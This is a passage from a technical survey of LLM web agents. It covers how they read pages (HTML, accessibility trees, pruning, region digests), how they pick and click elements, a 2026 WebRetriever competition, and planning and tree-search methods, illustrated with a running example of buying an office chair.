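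A follow-up by the same group suggests another reason why HTML helped. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a page whose removal makes a successful agent fail. They took a step from a successful run, deleted whatever the agent had named as relevant, and ran the rest of the task again. If the agent failed twice, they narrowed the deletion until restoring any single item removed the failure. On WorkArena this produced 59 sets of critical items, and 80 percent of the sets contained only one item, such as an element's text or an attribute.

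Text appeared in 30.5 percent of the sets, `id` attributes in 16.9 percent and `class` attributes in 10.2 percent. Programmers write ids and class names for their own scripts and styles, and accessibility trees normally omit them. On ServiceNow, at least, these names apparently help a model tell similar controls apart. The test doesn't prove that agents using the tree fail because it lacks these names, since all the agents tested read HTML. On WebLinx, a benchmark that draws on many websites, text mattered far more (59.5 percent) and class names less (7.1 percent), so the advantage of HTML may be smaller elsewhere.

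The main limitation of *Read More, Think More* is that all of its tasks run on one enterprise platform, under a 15-step limit. Its results also apply only to agents that identify elements by reference, not to those that click at coordinates.

### Showing earlier pages as well

Enomoto and colleagues also tried adding past observations to the current one, using the tree for all of them. Including the previous nine pages in full improved all nine configurations they tested. GPT-5.1 (high) rose from 55.8 to 58.8 percent, and Gemini with the small thinking budget rose from 28.5 to 39.4 percent. Agents with a history tended to repeat their previous action less often, particularly when their thinking budget was small.

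Nine full trees brought the input to 39,011 tokens per step. Sending only the character-by-character differences between each page and the one before cut that to 13,670 and usually worked about as well. GPT-5.1 (high) again reached 58.8 percent. o3-mini rose from 43.3 percent with full pages to 46.1 percent with differences, while Gemini with the small budget fell from 39.4 to 33.3 percent.

For GPT-5.1 (high), a detailed view of the current page helped far more than a record of earlier pages. For Gemini with the small budget, history helped more, adding almost 11 points compared with 6 for HTML. The experiment did not test HTML and history together.

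### Adding a screenshot to the tree

Playwright's documentation describes the token use of screenshots as high, but in the WorkArena runs, adding one to the tree raised GPT-5.1's average input by only 726 tokens, to 7,446, a small fraction of what HTML uses. Most models gained only one to seven points, and with 330 tasks a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found no significant difference in a smaller comparison on a calendar site, where Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 tasks with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with both the tree and a screenshot.

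Screenshots matter more when the work is visual. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, had agents research a subject on the web and turn the results into documents, spreadsheets and slides in Google's online office programs. They scored each result against a list of checks, some of them on layout and colour. Adding screenshots to the tree raised the share of checks passed from 38.0 to 46.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 13.6 to 39.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. On slides alone, Claude's share rose from 12.5 to 48.9 percent. Neither model fully completed any of the 110 tasks, with or without screenshots.

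### Ways of shortening a page

Full HTML slows down even a model that can use it. In the follow-up study's WorkArena tests, the open model Qwen3.5-122B took 65.7 seconds per step with the whole page. Trees can also be very long, and *Weasel* (2026) cites one of 180,000 tokens. Agent programs therefore often shorten a page before the model reads it.

The simplest way is a fixed rule, such as deleting scripts or keeping only the elements that appear in the accessibility tree. A program can also rank elements by their similarity to the task and keep the top 50, or ask a language model to choose. Enomoto and colleagues compared eleven such methods, counting the unshortened page and a random selection as two of them. Here are six, with success rates from 33 WorkArena tasks run twice each:

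| How the program shortens the HTML | Share kept | Success rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortening | 100% | 48.5% | 65.7 |
| Keeps what is in the accessibility tree | 50% | 36.4% | 34.8 |
| Ranks elements by shared words | 24% | 12.1% | 30.6 |
| Ranks elements by similarity of meaning | 26% | 28.8% | 34.2 |
| Asks a language model to choose (FocusAgent) | 22% | 31.8% | 210.5 |
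| Applies a pruning program tuned to the benchmark | 18% | 40.9% | 30.2 |

The times for the two ranking methods and FocusAgent are averages over several settings. With so few tasks, most gaps between neighbouring methods could be due to chance, but word matching is clearly worse than the tuned program. Much of FocusAgent's slowness comes from the test setup. As designed, FocusAgent uses a lightweight model to pick lines from an accessibility tree, which shortened pages by more than half, according to *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026). In this test, a very large model read the entire HTML first.

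A language model wrote the tuned program by revising a simple one over many rounds, keeping changes that preserved the critical items in a separate set of pages. The program is ordinary code and runs in about a tenth of a second. It keeps links, buttons, menus, form fields, any element that shares a word with the task or the agent's earlier actions, and a fixed list of attributes.

Two cases from the study show how shortening a page can remove information the agent needs. In one, the agent had to choose "dd/MM/yyyy" from a menu of date formats. The option shares no words with the task, so word matching dropped it even when allowed to keep 500 elements. The tuned program kept it because it keeps every menu option. In the other case, the agent had to pick a field for a list filter, and the only critical cue was the class name of a neighbouring menu. The tuned program had removed all class names,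 and the agent clicked the wrong control.

Vardanyan's company uses a small model to choose which parts of the tree to keep, which cuts it from about 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000. The main model can request anything that is missing, so it made 34 percent more calls in his test, but the total cost still fell by 57 percent. The company instructs the small model to keep all controls and trim repetitive lists to their first five items. In the chair shop, if the agent had not yet sorted the results, the best-rated chair could be sixth and therefore left out. A note in the trimmed tree gives the range of missing references, but the main model has to infer that it needs them.

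Some programs keep only a page's text. This suits agents that gather information from many pages, but it would be useless for the chair order. As *Web$hell* (2026) notes, keeping only the text can discard the structure and attributes that an agent needs to use buttons and input fields.

### Dividing a page into regions

The methods above judge elements one at a time. Kwon and Lee argue for larger units, because a button's meaning often depends on what surrounds it and a tree's nesting follows the page's markup more than its purpose. They also measured how much pages change during the recorded tasks in Mind2Web. Of the actions that left the agent on the same page, 52.9 percent neither added nor removed elements, so resending the whole page at every step is mostly repetition.

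Their system, Region4Web, and the program that feeds its output to an agent, PageDigest, work like this:

1. A small classifier moves up the accessibility tree from its tips and decides at each link whether to keep a child with its parent or cut it off. The resulting pieces are regions, such as a search form or a product card.
2. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters writes down each region's purpose and current state.
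3. The agent's own model reads these descriptions along with the task and selects the regions it needs. It then sees those in full and only the purpose of each of the others.
4. Until the agent moves to a new page, the program updates this digest with whatever the page adds, removes or changes. If the model finds that something is missing, it can use an action called `view_all` to see every region in full.

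In the chair shop, the model might receive the filters and the product list in full and the footer as one line. After it sets the maximum price, the Oslo chair would disappear from the list, and the three new chairs would appear as a separate group of additions.

Kwon and Lee tested PageDigest on WebArena with four models. On average, it cut the page text from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens per step and raised the success rate by 2.3 points. GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 45.2 to 47.5 percent with 30 percent less text. All four models improved overall, but not on every site. GPT-5.1 fell from 65.1 to 60.5 percent on the discussion forum. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 53.8 to 46.2 percent on the shop administration site but rose from 22.9 to 38.6 percent on the shopping site. The reduction in text is well established, but the gain in success is so small that it is safer to conclude only that shortening did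 no harm overall.

A smaller test on 165 tasks gives some support to using regions. GPT-5.1 completed 48.5 percent of the tasks with the ordinary tree, 46.1 percent when a filter chose individual elements, and 53.9 percent with PageDigest. The PageDigest and filtered versions were nearly the same length. The gap between PageDigest and the ordinary tree is about nine tasks.

These results are compatible with GPT-5.1's large gain from HTML on WorkArena. PageDigest rearranges and trims the accessibility tree, so its baseline already lacks the class names and stacking order that HTML can supply. No experiment here compares a digest of regions with full HTML on the same tasks.

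Summaries can also mislead. In one of Kwon and Lee's examples, from a forum about books, a region contains a link to "books", an image labelled "Subscribe via RSS" and a note that something was created four years ago. The region is probably the forum's sidebar, but the small model gave its purpose as "Book listing" and described it as a single book. If the agent's model passes over that region, it receives only "Book listing" for it until it calls `view_all`, which agents did in 38.1 percent of tasks. In the 50 failed runs that Kwon and Lee examined, the model missed a region it needed in five and chose a wrong action in 45, though some of those 45 also had other causes.

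## How the agent picks an element and acts on it

Once the model has decided to buy the Turin chair, it has to tell the agent program which button it means. The chair page has two buttons labelled "Add to basket", and the model can single out the right one in four ways:

| Form | What the model writes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | `#results li:nth-child(2) button` | The shop sorts the list, and the second item is now another chair |
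| Element reference | `click('25')` | The shop rebuilds the list, and number 25 no longer leads anywhere |
| Coordinate | `click(812, 431)` | A banner loads and pushes the list down, so the click lands on something else |
| Driver code | `page.getByRole('listitem').filter({hasText: 'Turin'}).getByRole('button').click()` | The shop adds a "Turin Plus" chair, and two buttons match |

Playwright's tools for models accept either a reference or a selector. Its documentation recommends references, because each one points to the exact element the model was just shown. A selector that a model writes from an accessibility tree is partly a guess, since the tree leaves out most ids and class names. Some agents also accept two forms, as in *Back to Basics* (2026), where a click takes either an element number or a coordinate on a scale from 0 to 1000.

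Driver code is the most flexible form because it can combine several actions in one reply. It is also the riskiest, because code can do much more than click. Some agent programs avoid this risk by having the model write what looks like code but never running it. In *StatePortal* (2026), the program parses each call, checks its values and translates it into one action from a fixed list.

### SeeAct and the grounding problem

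Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, that deciding on an action and finding its element are separate problems. Their agent, SeeAct, had GPT-4V look at a screenshot and describe the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A second step, called grounding, matched the description to an element on the page. SeeAct completed 37.8 percent of 90 live-website tasks when it did the grounding itself, and 51.1 percent, or 12 more tasks, when people picked the element that the model had described. The agent still failed almost half the tasks with human help, so grounding was a serious problem in 2024 but not the only one.

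Zheng and colleagues compared three automatic methods on recorded pages:

- The model gave the element's text and type, and a program searched the DOM for a match. This got 12 to 19 percent of single steps right, depending on the test set. Many elements have no text of their own, or have it in a neighbouring element.
- The model read a number off a marked screenshot, which got 14 to 24 percent right.
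- The model chose from a list of candidate elements written as HTML, which got 33 to 42 percent right.

When people did the grounding, the figure was 62 to 65 percent. In 54 of 100 examined cases where GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong number from a marked screenshot, it had made up a label for an element that had none. In the other 46, it had attached the wrong label to the right element.

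Models have improved a great deal at this since. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, tested them on 2,910 short tasks, each built around one kind of control, such as a date picker or a filterable table. People needed 2.7 steps on average. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the models:

| Model | Tree and screenshot, element numbers | Marked screenshot, element numbers | Plain screenshot, coordinates |
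|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini lost 34 points when it had to work from a plain screenshot and click at coordinates, whereas GPT-5.4 did slightly better that way than with element numbers. The columns differ in what the model sees as well as in how it names its target, so aim alone doesn't explain the loss. The gap between the tree and plain screenshots was wider on cluttered pages and where controls were close together. All the agents together averaged below 60 percent on sliders, drag-and-drop lists and splitters (the bars that resize two neighbouring panels), though people finished them in one or two steps. Guan and colleagues point out that such errors compound. If a task contains five critical interactions and each independently works 80 percent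 of the time, the whole task works about 33 percent of the time.

### How an element reference works and expires

An element reference passes through five steps:

1. The agent program goes through the page and numbers its elements. Playwright numbers every node that the accessibility tree exposes, and adds a prefix for elements inside an iframe, which is a page embedded in another page. `f1e12` is an element in the first iframe.
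2. The program stores what each number stands for. In *Prune4Web* (2025), it stores details such as the element's XPath and CSS selector.
3. The model reads the numbered page and replies `click('25')`.
4. The program looks up 25. If the number isn't there, the model has invented it or is using an old one.
5. The driver acts on the element. The program in *Prune4Web* first tries an ordinary click and, if that fails, sends a click event to the element by JavaScript. This rescues some clicks on pages with complicated scripts, but like Playwright's `dispatchEvent` it can also press a covered button.

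The page keeps running while the model generates its answer, so the shop's script may redraw the list of chairs in that time. If the program stored a reference to the button, such as a WebDriver element ID, the lookup fails once the script replaces that button. If it stored a selector based on position, the agent may buy a different chair without getting an error. The script can also keep the old nodes and change their text. Number 25 then still leads to the same button, but the text beside it is now "Bergen chair".

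React and Vue, two common libraries for building pages, typically reuse nodes in this way, according to the notes on a code change to one browser tool, *fix: keep interactive nodes in snapshot*. The tool compares an element with its description in the snapshot and refuses to act if the two differ. In the chair shop, comparing only role and name would not help, because all of these buttons have the same role and are named "Add to basket". The program would also have to compare the surrounding list item.

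Another safeguard is to number the snapshots and reject any action that refers to an old one. *Nexus* (2026) tested this on a page where an outside program changed the selected item after the agent's first snapshot. When the agent program had taken a newer snapshot, the check rejected the outdated action in both attempts. When it had not, the old snapshot still counted as the latest, and the agent carried out the outdated action both times. Four attempts are very few, but the result follows from the design, because the check compares snapshots only with each other, not with the current page.

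Discarding every reference after any change is safe but wasteful. Kwon and Lee found that only 2.5 percent of the steps that stayed on a page changed more than 90 percent of its elements, so most references would usually still be good. Checks for stale references can also be faulty. In the bug report *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a click tool that rejected new references on a static page with a single button, although the tool for filling in text accepted the same references.

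### From a point in a screenshot to a click

Coordinates don't expire in this way, but they need converting. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a click tool that takes a position in CSS pixels, the unit web pages use for layout, measured from the top left corner of the viewport, the visible part of the page. Positions in a full-page screenshot or a resized image are measured differently.

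The first difference comes from scrolling. If a button is 1,450 pixels from the top of the page and the user has scrolled down by 900, the click should land 550 pixels from the top of the visible area. A program that omits the subtraction clicks far below the visible area.

For a resized image, the program has to multiply by the ratio of the two widths, and likewise for the heights:

$$x_{\text{click}} = x_{\text{model}} \cdot \frac{W_{\text{viewport}}}{W_{\text{image}}}, \qquad y_{\text{click}} = y_{\text{model}} \cdot \frac{H_{\text{viewport}}}{H_{\text{image}}}$$

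Without this step, clicks can land in the wrong place, as happened with an early scaling error in WebFovea. The viewport was 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the model received an image of about 1440 by 810. On a film search page, the model gave the point (287, 400) for an option labelled "Movie". Multiplying by 4/3 gives (383, 533) on the real page, but the program clicked at (285, 396), about 168 pixels away. After the correction, the model gave (284, 396) for the same option, and the program clicked it successfully at (379, 528).

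An error of this kind is easy to overlook because it is small near the top left corner and grows with distance from it. A click meant for (100, 60) lands at (75, 45), which may still be inside a wide button, while one meant for (1600, 900) lands at (1200, 675). Han noticed in the logs that none of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run fell to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810.

A scale from 0 to 1000 avoids the dependence on image size. Li, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks*, have the model give a position $(u, v)$ on that scale, and convert it for a viewport of width $W$ and height $H$:

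$$x = \text{round}\left(\tfrac{u}{1000}(W-1)\right), \qquad y = \text{round}\left(\tfrac{v}{1000}(H-1)\right)$$

On the same 1920 by 1080 page, (197, 489) becomes (378, 528). Each unit is about two pixels wide, so rounding hardly matters. The model's error in locating the target matters more when targets are small. On a calendar with day cells 24 pixels wide, a click 13 pixels to one side of the centre picks the wrong day. Li and colleagues therefore draw a grid of 16 columns and 12 rows on the screenshot. The model can first name the grid cell that contains the target, then describe the target's edges, and then give a point inside them.

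### Layout that shifts before the click lands

A click at a correctly converted coordinate can still miss if the page moves before the click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a page on which a banner appears after two seconds and displaces a button. Qwen3.8-27B picked its click position from the first screenshot, and the click missed in all 100 trials. In another 100 trials, just before clicking, the program replaced that position with the button's position in a newer screenshot, without asking the model again, and every click hit.

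The agent could instead show the model the new screenshot and let it choose again, but this takes time, and the page can move again. In another of their tests, with a slowly drifting balloon as the target, the original click hit in all 100 trials, while a second call to the model made all 100 miss. Asking again worked well when the target jumped once and then stayed still. Updating the position took about a millisecond but required code written for each task. It also can't help when the right action has changed, for example if the Turin chair sells out.

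Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a general definition of the problem. They write $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ for the element or value that action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$. If $s_c$ is the page as the agent saw it and $s_u$ is the page at the moment of the click, the action goes astray when

$$\text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

In a test of ten open-source agents, each failed on at least one kind of page change. Agents that click at coordinates were vulnerable to layout changes, while agents that act on elements usually either hit the intended one or got an error. The difference came from how the agent acted, not from what the model had read. One agent, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed in the same way as agents that see only screenshots. Element references don't protect against changed content,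 however. If the Turin chair's price rises from 179 to 219 euros while the model is thinking, `click('25')` still buys the chair at the higher price.

A program can also check for changes before it reuses an old position. The program in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) computes three fingerprints of the page after every action that alters it, and triggers a new visual reading if the page no longer matches the last reading. One fingerprint covers the number of interactive elements, their tags and a sample of their labels. Sorting the chairs could leave this fingerprint unchanged, because the same buttons would still be there, in a different order.

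### The WebRetriever benchmark

Two entries in a 2026 competition give a fuller picture of how much these details matter on real websites. The competition used WebRetriever, a benchmark by Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites in several languages. It has three parts, which its makers call protocols:

- Protocol I has 1,000 tasks and tests whether the agent can reach the right page with the right filters set.
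- Protocol II also has 1,000 tasks, 550 of them shared with Protocol I, and gives the agent written instructions for using the site.
- Protocol III has 100 tasks and requires an exact answer as well. One task asks for the direct prerequisites of an algorithms course in MIT's 2021–2022 catalogue.

In the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its computer-use mode scored highest on Protocol III, with a success rate of 21 percent. SeeAct, running on GPT-4o, scored 6 percent. Gemini's rate was 43 percent when it didn't have to extract an exact answer, so about half of its apparent successes failed at that last stage. By September 2026, an agent running on Claude 4.8 Opus had reached 47 percent on the public leaderboard.

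The competition's organisers ran each team's code on 100 hidden tasks of the Protocol III type. The scores therefore don't cover the whole benchmark, and they aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard, which uses a different task set.

### WebFovea: the same model with a different agent program

WebFovea came second with 57 percent. Han used Claude Opus 4.6 in all four submissions and changed only the agent program. Between the model's reply and its next view of the page, the program has to parse the reply, carry out the action, report the effect and show the model what it needs. Han found faults in all four steps.

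The model sometimes added chat-formatting markers to its replies, and the program parsed them as part of the text to type into search boxes. This happened in 15 of 305 runs. Han could score 13 of those, and one succeeded, compared with 41.7 percent of the runs without the markers. A filter for the markers corrected all 551 affected steps in the recorded runs and left the other 7,154 unchanged.

Several kinds of action never reached the page. A browser draws the list of a standard drop-down menu outside the page itself, so the list doesn't appear in the screenshot, and in one task the model clicked the same menu nine times before it stopped. WebFovea's `select` action finds the menu at the coordinate the model gives and sets the option through the DOM. According to the original instructions, the model could also press Enter by ending its text with a line break, but the program never pressed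 the key. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions.

The program could also misreport the result of a click to the model. It compared only the main page before and after each click, so when a click worked inside an iframe, it reported no change and the model abandoned an action that had succeeded. Han made the program compare the iframe as well. If a click there has no effect, the program now sends the mouse events directly to the element.

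Han tested most of the changes on small groups of tasks, some of them chosen because they had failed:

| Change | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scaling of coordinates, with some other changes | 24 | 8 | 20 |
| Reliable text entry, including Enter | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Hovering to reveal values on charts, with the scaling fix | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Direct mouse events in iframes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
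| Limit of 80 steps instead of 40 | 8 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Telling the model that nothing had changed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading text from the DOM to verify an answer | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The scaling fix came with a large drop in the share of tasks that ran out of steps, from 67 to 4 percent. The row about adding notes to tell the model that nothing had changed is evidence against the title of Han's paper, *When the Model Is Right but the Click Is Wrong*. In those ten tasks, the model acknowledged these notes in its reasoning but repeated the same useless action until Han had the program enforce limits on repetition.

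The official scores rose with each submission:

| Date in 2026 | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31 | Correct scaling, `select`, hovering, a ban on typing web addresses |
| 31 August | 41 | Text search on the page, a back button, better distribution of tasks |
| 1 September | 46 | Marker filter, reliable text entry, reading text from the DOM |
| 2 September | 57 | Direct mouse events in iframes, 80 steps, retries when a call to the model fails |

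The score rose 26 points with the same model, which is strong evidence that the agent program matters. That rise excludes the effect of the largest single repair, the scaling fix, because the first submission already included it. But better clicking doesn't account for all 26 points. The first submission ran out of time after 79 tasks, and Han estimates that about 7 of the next 10 points came from finishing more tasks. Each score also comes from one run on live websites, so the rise from 41 to 46 could be chance.

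Han also sorted the 100 public tasks by their best outcome in any run. About 55 were solved, 16 were on sites that Han's network could not reach, and 13 had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition. Only three failed because the model made a wrong decision or never found the right path. This count understates how often the model decides wrongly, because a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in one run, even if it decided wrongly in most of them.

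### The winning system

Li and colleagues won the competition with 59 percent, using Qwen3.7-Plus and nearly the opposite design. Their agent works through Playwright MCP and normally clicks by element reference. It uses a vision model only when the accessibility tree lacks something, such as the height of a bar in a chart or a usable reference for a control. The vision model returns a position on the grid, and the main model decides whether to click there. The program measures the viewport before and after this step and takes a new screenshot if the size has changed. The team acknowledges that this check can't fully prevent errors from animations or late-loading content.

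Much of the system deals with faults in the browser connection. A tool call times out after 180 seconds. After the first or second timeout in a row, the model receives an error message and can try something else. A third ends the task. If the browser disconnects, the program records the current task as failed and rebuilds the connection for the next one. A supervising process restarts any worker that hangs, at most twice. These measures mainly protect the tasks still in the queue, which can be worth several points in a timed competition, as Han's first submission showed.

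Li and colleagues did not test the parts of their system separately, so we can't tell from their report how much the grid or the fault recovery contributed. We also can't tell from the system's two-point margin over WebFovea whether references or coordinates work better, because the two systems used different models and each combines both methods. WebFovea's model sees only screenshots, but its program uses the DOM for menus, text fields and iframes. Li and colleagues' system starts from the accessibility tree and uses screenshots for what the tree leaves out.

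## How the agent plans, remembers and recovers

To put the right chair in the basket, an agent has to take several actions in a workable order and notice when one of them has no effect. In some agents the model chooses one action at a time. In others it writes out subgoals before it starts, or compares several possible actions before committing to one. A subgoal is an intermediate result that usually takes several actions to reach, such as a list that shows only chairs under 200 euros.

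### One step at a time, or a plan first

The step-by-step method, which papers call ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), is the basic loop with nothing added. The chair order might go like this:

| Step | What the page shows | The model's reasoning, shortened | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All chairs, the Oslo chair first | The price limit isn't set | Type 200 into the price field |
| 2 | The Turin chair, the Bergen chair and two others | The list isn't in rating order | Choose "Rating" in the menu |
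| 3 | The Bergen chair first, 4.8 stars | This is the top one | Click its "Add to basket" button |
| 4 | A panel that asks for a colour | The basket is still empty | Click "Grey" |
| 5 | One Bergen chair in the basket | The task is done | Stop |

The model handled the colour panel because it looked at the page after every action. The risk of this method is that at step 2, with the Bergen chair already on the screen at 4.8 stars, the model may buy it without sorting, even if page two of the results has a chair with 4.9. *WebUncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake with books on Amazon, where an agent picks the best-rated book on the current page and ignores the site's rating filter.

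An agent that plans first would start with a list of subgoals, each with a condition that shows when it is complete:

1. Show only office chairs under 200 euros. Every price in the list is below 200.
2. Sort them by rating. The menu reads "Rating".
3. Put the first chair in the basket. The basket holds one chair, the one that was at the top.

This plan makes the agent less likely to skip the sorting. But the model wrote it before seeing the colour panel, so the plan has no step for choosing a colour. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a plan that relies on a "Publication Year" filter that Amazon's sidebar doesn't have.

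In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) compared a planning agent with a step-by-step agent on WebArena's 812 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini and Playwright. The planning agent writes a full list of actions from the first page, then receives that list and the current page at every step. It completed 36.29 percent of the tasks, and the step-by-step agent completed 38.41 percent. Both totals are hard to believe, because the paper's success rates for individual sites are all below 13 percent, and WebArena's original agent completed only 16.5 percent when Zhang and colleagues ran it with the stronger GPT-4-Turbo.

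The step counts are more useful. People needed 7.9 steps on average, the step-by-step agent 15.0 and the planning agent 20.2. Shahnovsky and Dror also recorded their own route through 794 of the tasks and checked how often an agent that left this route returned to a later point on it. The step-by-step agent did so after 36 percent of its departures, and the planning agent after 31 percent. Some departures were probably harmless, since a task can have more than one good route, but others were mistakes. One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard, and the plan didn't include switching the map's travel mode to walking, a setting that a person sees as soon as the page opens.

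Planning may help more on longer tasks. *WebDART* (2026) divides a task into navigating, extracting information and carrying out the final actions, and revises this division as new pages appear. It beat earlier agents by up to 13.7 points on WebChoreArena, but only matched them on the easier WebArena. According to a blog post, *From Human Problem-Solving to Hierarchical Planning-Based Web Agents* (2026), a current agent asked to find three ergonomic office chairs under $400, each from a different brand, will probably find one or two and then stop. This is a hypothetical example rather than a measured result, but a written plan with a slot for each chair would at least make the omission visible.

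Zhang and colleagues' system switches between planning the whole task and planning one subgoal at a time. Before each planning step, a model rates from 0 to 1 how unfamiliar and complicated the rest of the task looks. If the rating is low, the system writes a complete plan and takes its first subgoal. If it is high, the system chooses only the next subgoal and reassesses the task once the agent has reached it.

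### Searching over possible actions

A search agent keeps several options open. It builds a tree in which each node is a state of the page and each branch is an action, and it can return to an earlier node when a branch turns out badly. Zhang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that repeats four operations:

1. Selection. Starting from the current page, follow the most promising actions to a page that the agent has not yet explored further.
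2. Expansion. The model proposes several actions there and gives its confidence in each.
3. Evaluation. A model scores how promising the resulting page looks.
4. Updating. The program adds this score to the averages of all the actions that led there.

Selection has to balance actions that have done well against actions the agent has hardly tried. The program picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

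$$Q(a) + w \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's average score so far, $P(a)$ is the model's confidence as a share of its total confidence in all the candidates, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, and $N$ is the number of tries for all candidates together. The weight $w$ is 5 in their experiments.

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for setting the price first and 0.6 for sorting first, which makes the shares 0.6 and 0.4. The search has tried setting the price three times, with an average score of 0.5, and sorting once, with a score of 0.6. Setting the price comes to 0.5 + 5 × 0.6 × 2/4 = 2.0 and sorting comes to 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 × 2/2 = 2.6, so the search tries sorting next. If a page scores badly, the program also checks the confidences. If they are all low, it treats this as a sign that the model may be making things up and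 goes back to an earlier page. If several are high, it tries another candidate from the same page.

The whole system completed 46.9 percent of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4-Turbo. In the same comparison, WebPilot, an earlier agent that also uses tree search, completed 37.6 percent. AgentOccam, which picks its actions without search, completed 43.1 percent, so search alone does not guarantee a better agent.

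The need to undo actions is a bigger obstacle to search. An agent can easily remove a filter, but it can't take back a placed order or a sent message. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that most such methods assume an environment that can be reset or copied, which a shared live system usually can't be. In its approach, a model predicts the consequences of an action and, when the prediction is uncertain, can read the real system without changing anything. In the chair shop, the agent could look up the delivery terms before predicting what "Place order" would do.

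### Good plans in the hands of small models

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested whether planning is the main difficulty for web agents, in which case an agent with a good plan should do well. The study used three small models (GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on the 104 tasks in the Mind2Web-Live test set, which run on real websites. The agent's work has three layers. A planner writes subgoals, an executor turns each subgoal into clicks and other actions, and a checker decides after each attempt whether the agent has reached the subgoal. If the agent keeps failing, the model may revise the plan once.

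The plans came in three kinds. The human ones started as checkpoints that experts had marked for each task. GPT-5-nano turned the checkpoints into sentences, and the researchers corrected these by hand. The models wrote the other two kinds, one in plain language and one in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that gives each action preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For the chair shop, one action might read:

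```
(:action sort_by_rating
  :precondition (and (chairs-listed) (price-filter-set))
  :effect (sorted-by-rating))
```

The precondition rules out plans that sort before filtering, which matters if the shop resets the sort order whenever the filter changes. The checker looks for the effect.

GPT-5-nano's PDDL plans were shorter than its plain-language plans and closer to the human ones:

| | Human | Plain language | PDDL |
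|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals per plan | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Actions per task | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Human steps with one exact counterpart | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | – | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The models seldom left out a step. More often they added steps or specified details that couldn't yet be known, such as which menu to open. When the executor followed the plans, the human-written plans worked best and the PDDL plans came close.

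Even with human plans, however, GPT-5-nano reached every subgoal in only 38.5 percent of cases and completed 36.4 percent of the tasks. These are the results for all three models, in percent:

| | GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with human plans | 36.4 | 29.2 | 17.3 |
| Actions that changed nothing | 34.2 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| Direct page addresses that did not exist | 32.0 | 25.3 | 31.2 |
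| Actions outside the required site | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Failures with the same action more than three times | 10.4 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

The paper also gives Haiku's share of useless actions as 25.6 percent elsewhere. The counts may include some harmless actions, because the agent could save information for later without changing the page.

The share of invalid actions depended heavily on how the model had to express them. When GPT-5-nano wrote out the whole action, including the target element, 34 percent of its actions were invalid. When it chose a number from a list of the actions available on the page, 2 percent were invalid, but Aghzal and colleagues observed that an uncertain model often picked an arbitrary action from the list. With a third set of actions, which included searching the web and going directly to an address, 3 percent were invalid, but the model tended to leave the page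 for Google or a made-up address.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. In their framework, execution includes reading the page, finding the element, operating it and noticing when nothing happened. It also includes some planning, because a human plan with three subgoals leaves the model to work out how to reach each one. In one task, which asked for deals at a Six Flags amusement park, the human plan began with going to the park's page. Working from its own PDDL plan, the agent tried three times to choose the park from a drop-down list, clicking the list open between attempts, and failed each time. The model should have tried something else, but it is unclear from the log whether it had picked the wrong element or the tool couldn't operate that kind of list. WebFovea's early trouble with menus shows that the second is possible. The mistake was more clearly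 the model's in another task, where it had to filter job listings by the "Safety department" but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

The results may not carry over to stronger models, or to agents that see screenshots, because the agents tested read only text from the DOM. GPT-5-nano also judged whether the agents had reached subgoals and completed tasks, for all three models. The researchers checked 50 verdicts of each type by hand and agreed with 82 percent of the subgoal verdicts and 86 percent of the task verdicts. At that error rate, small differences between models or plans are weak evidence that one is better than another.

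### One round of replanning

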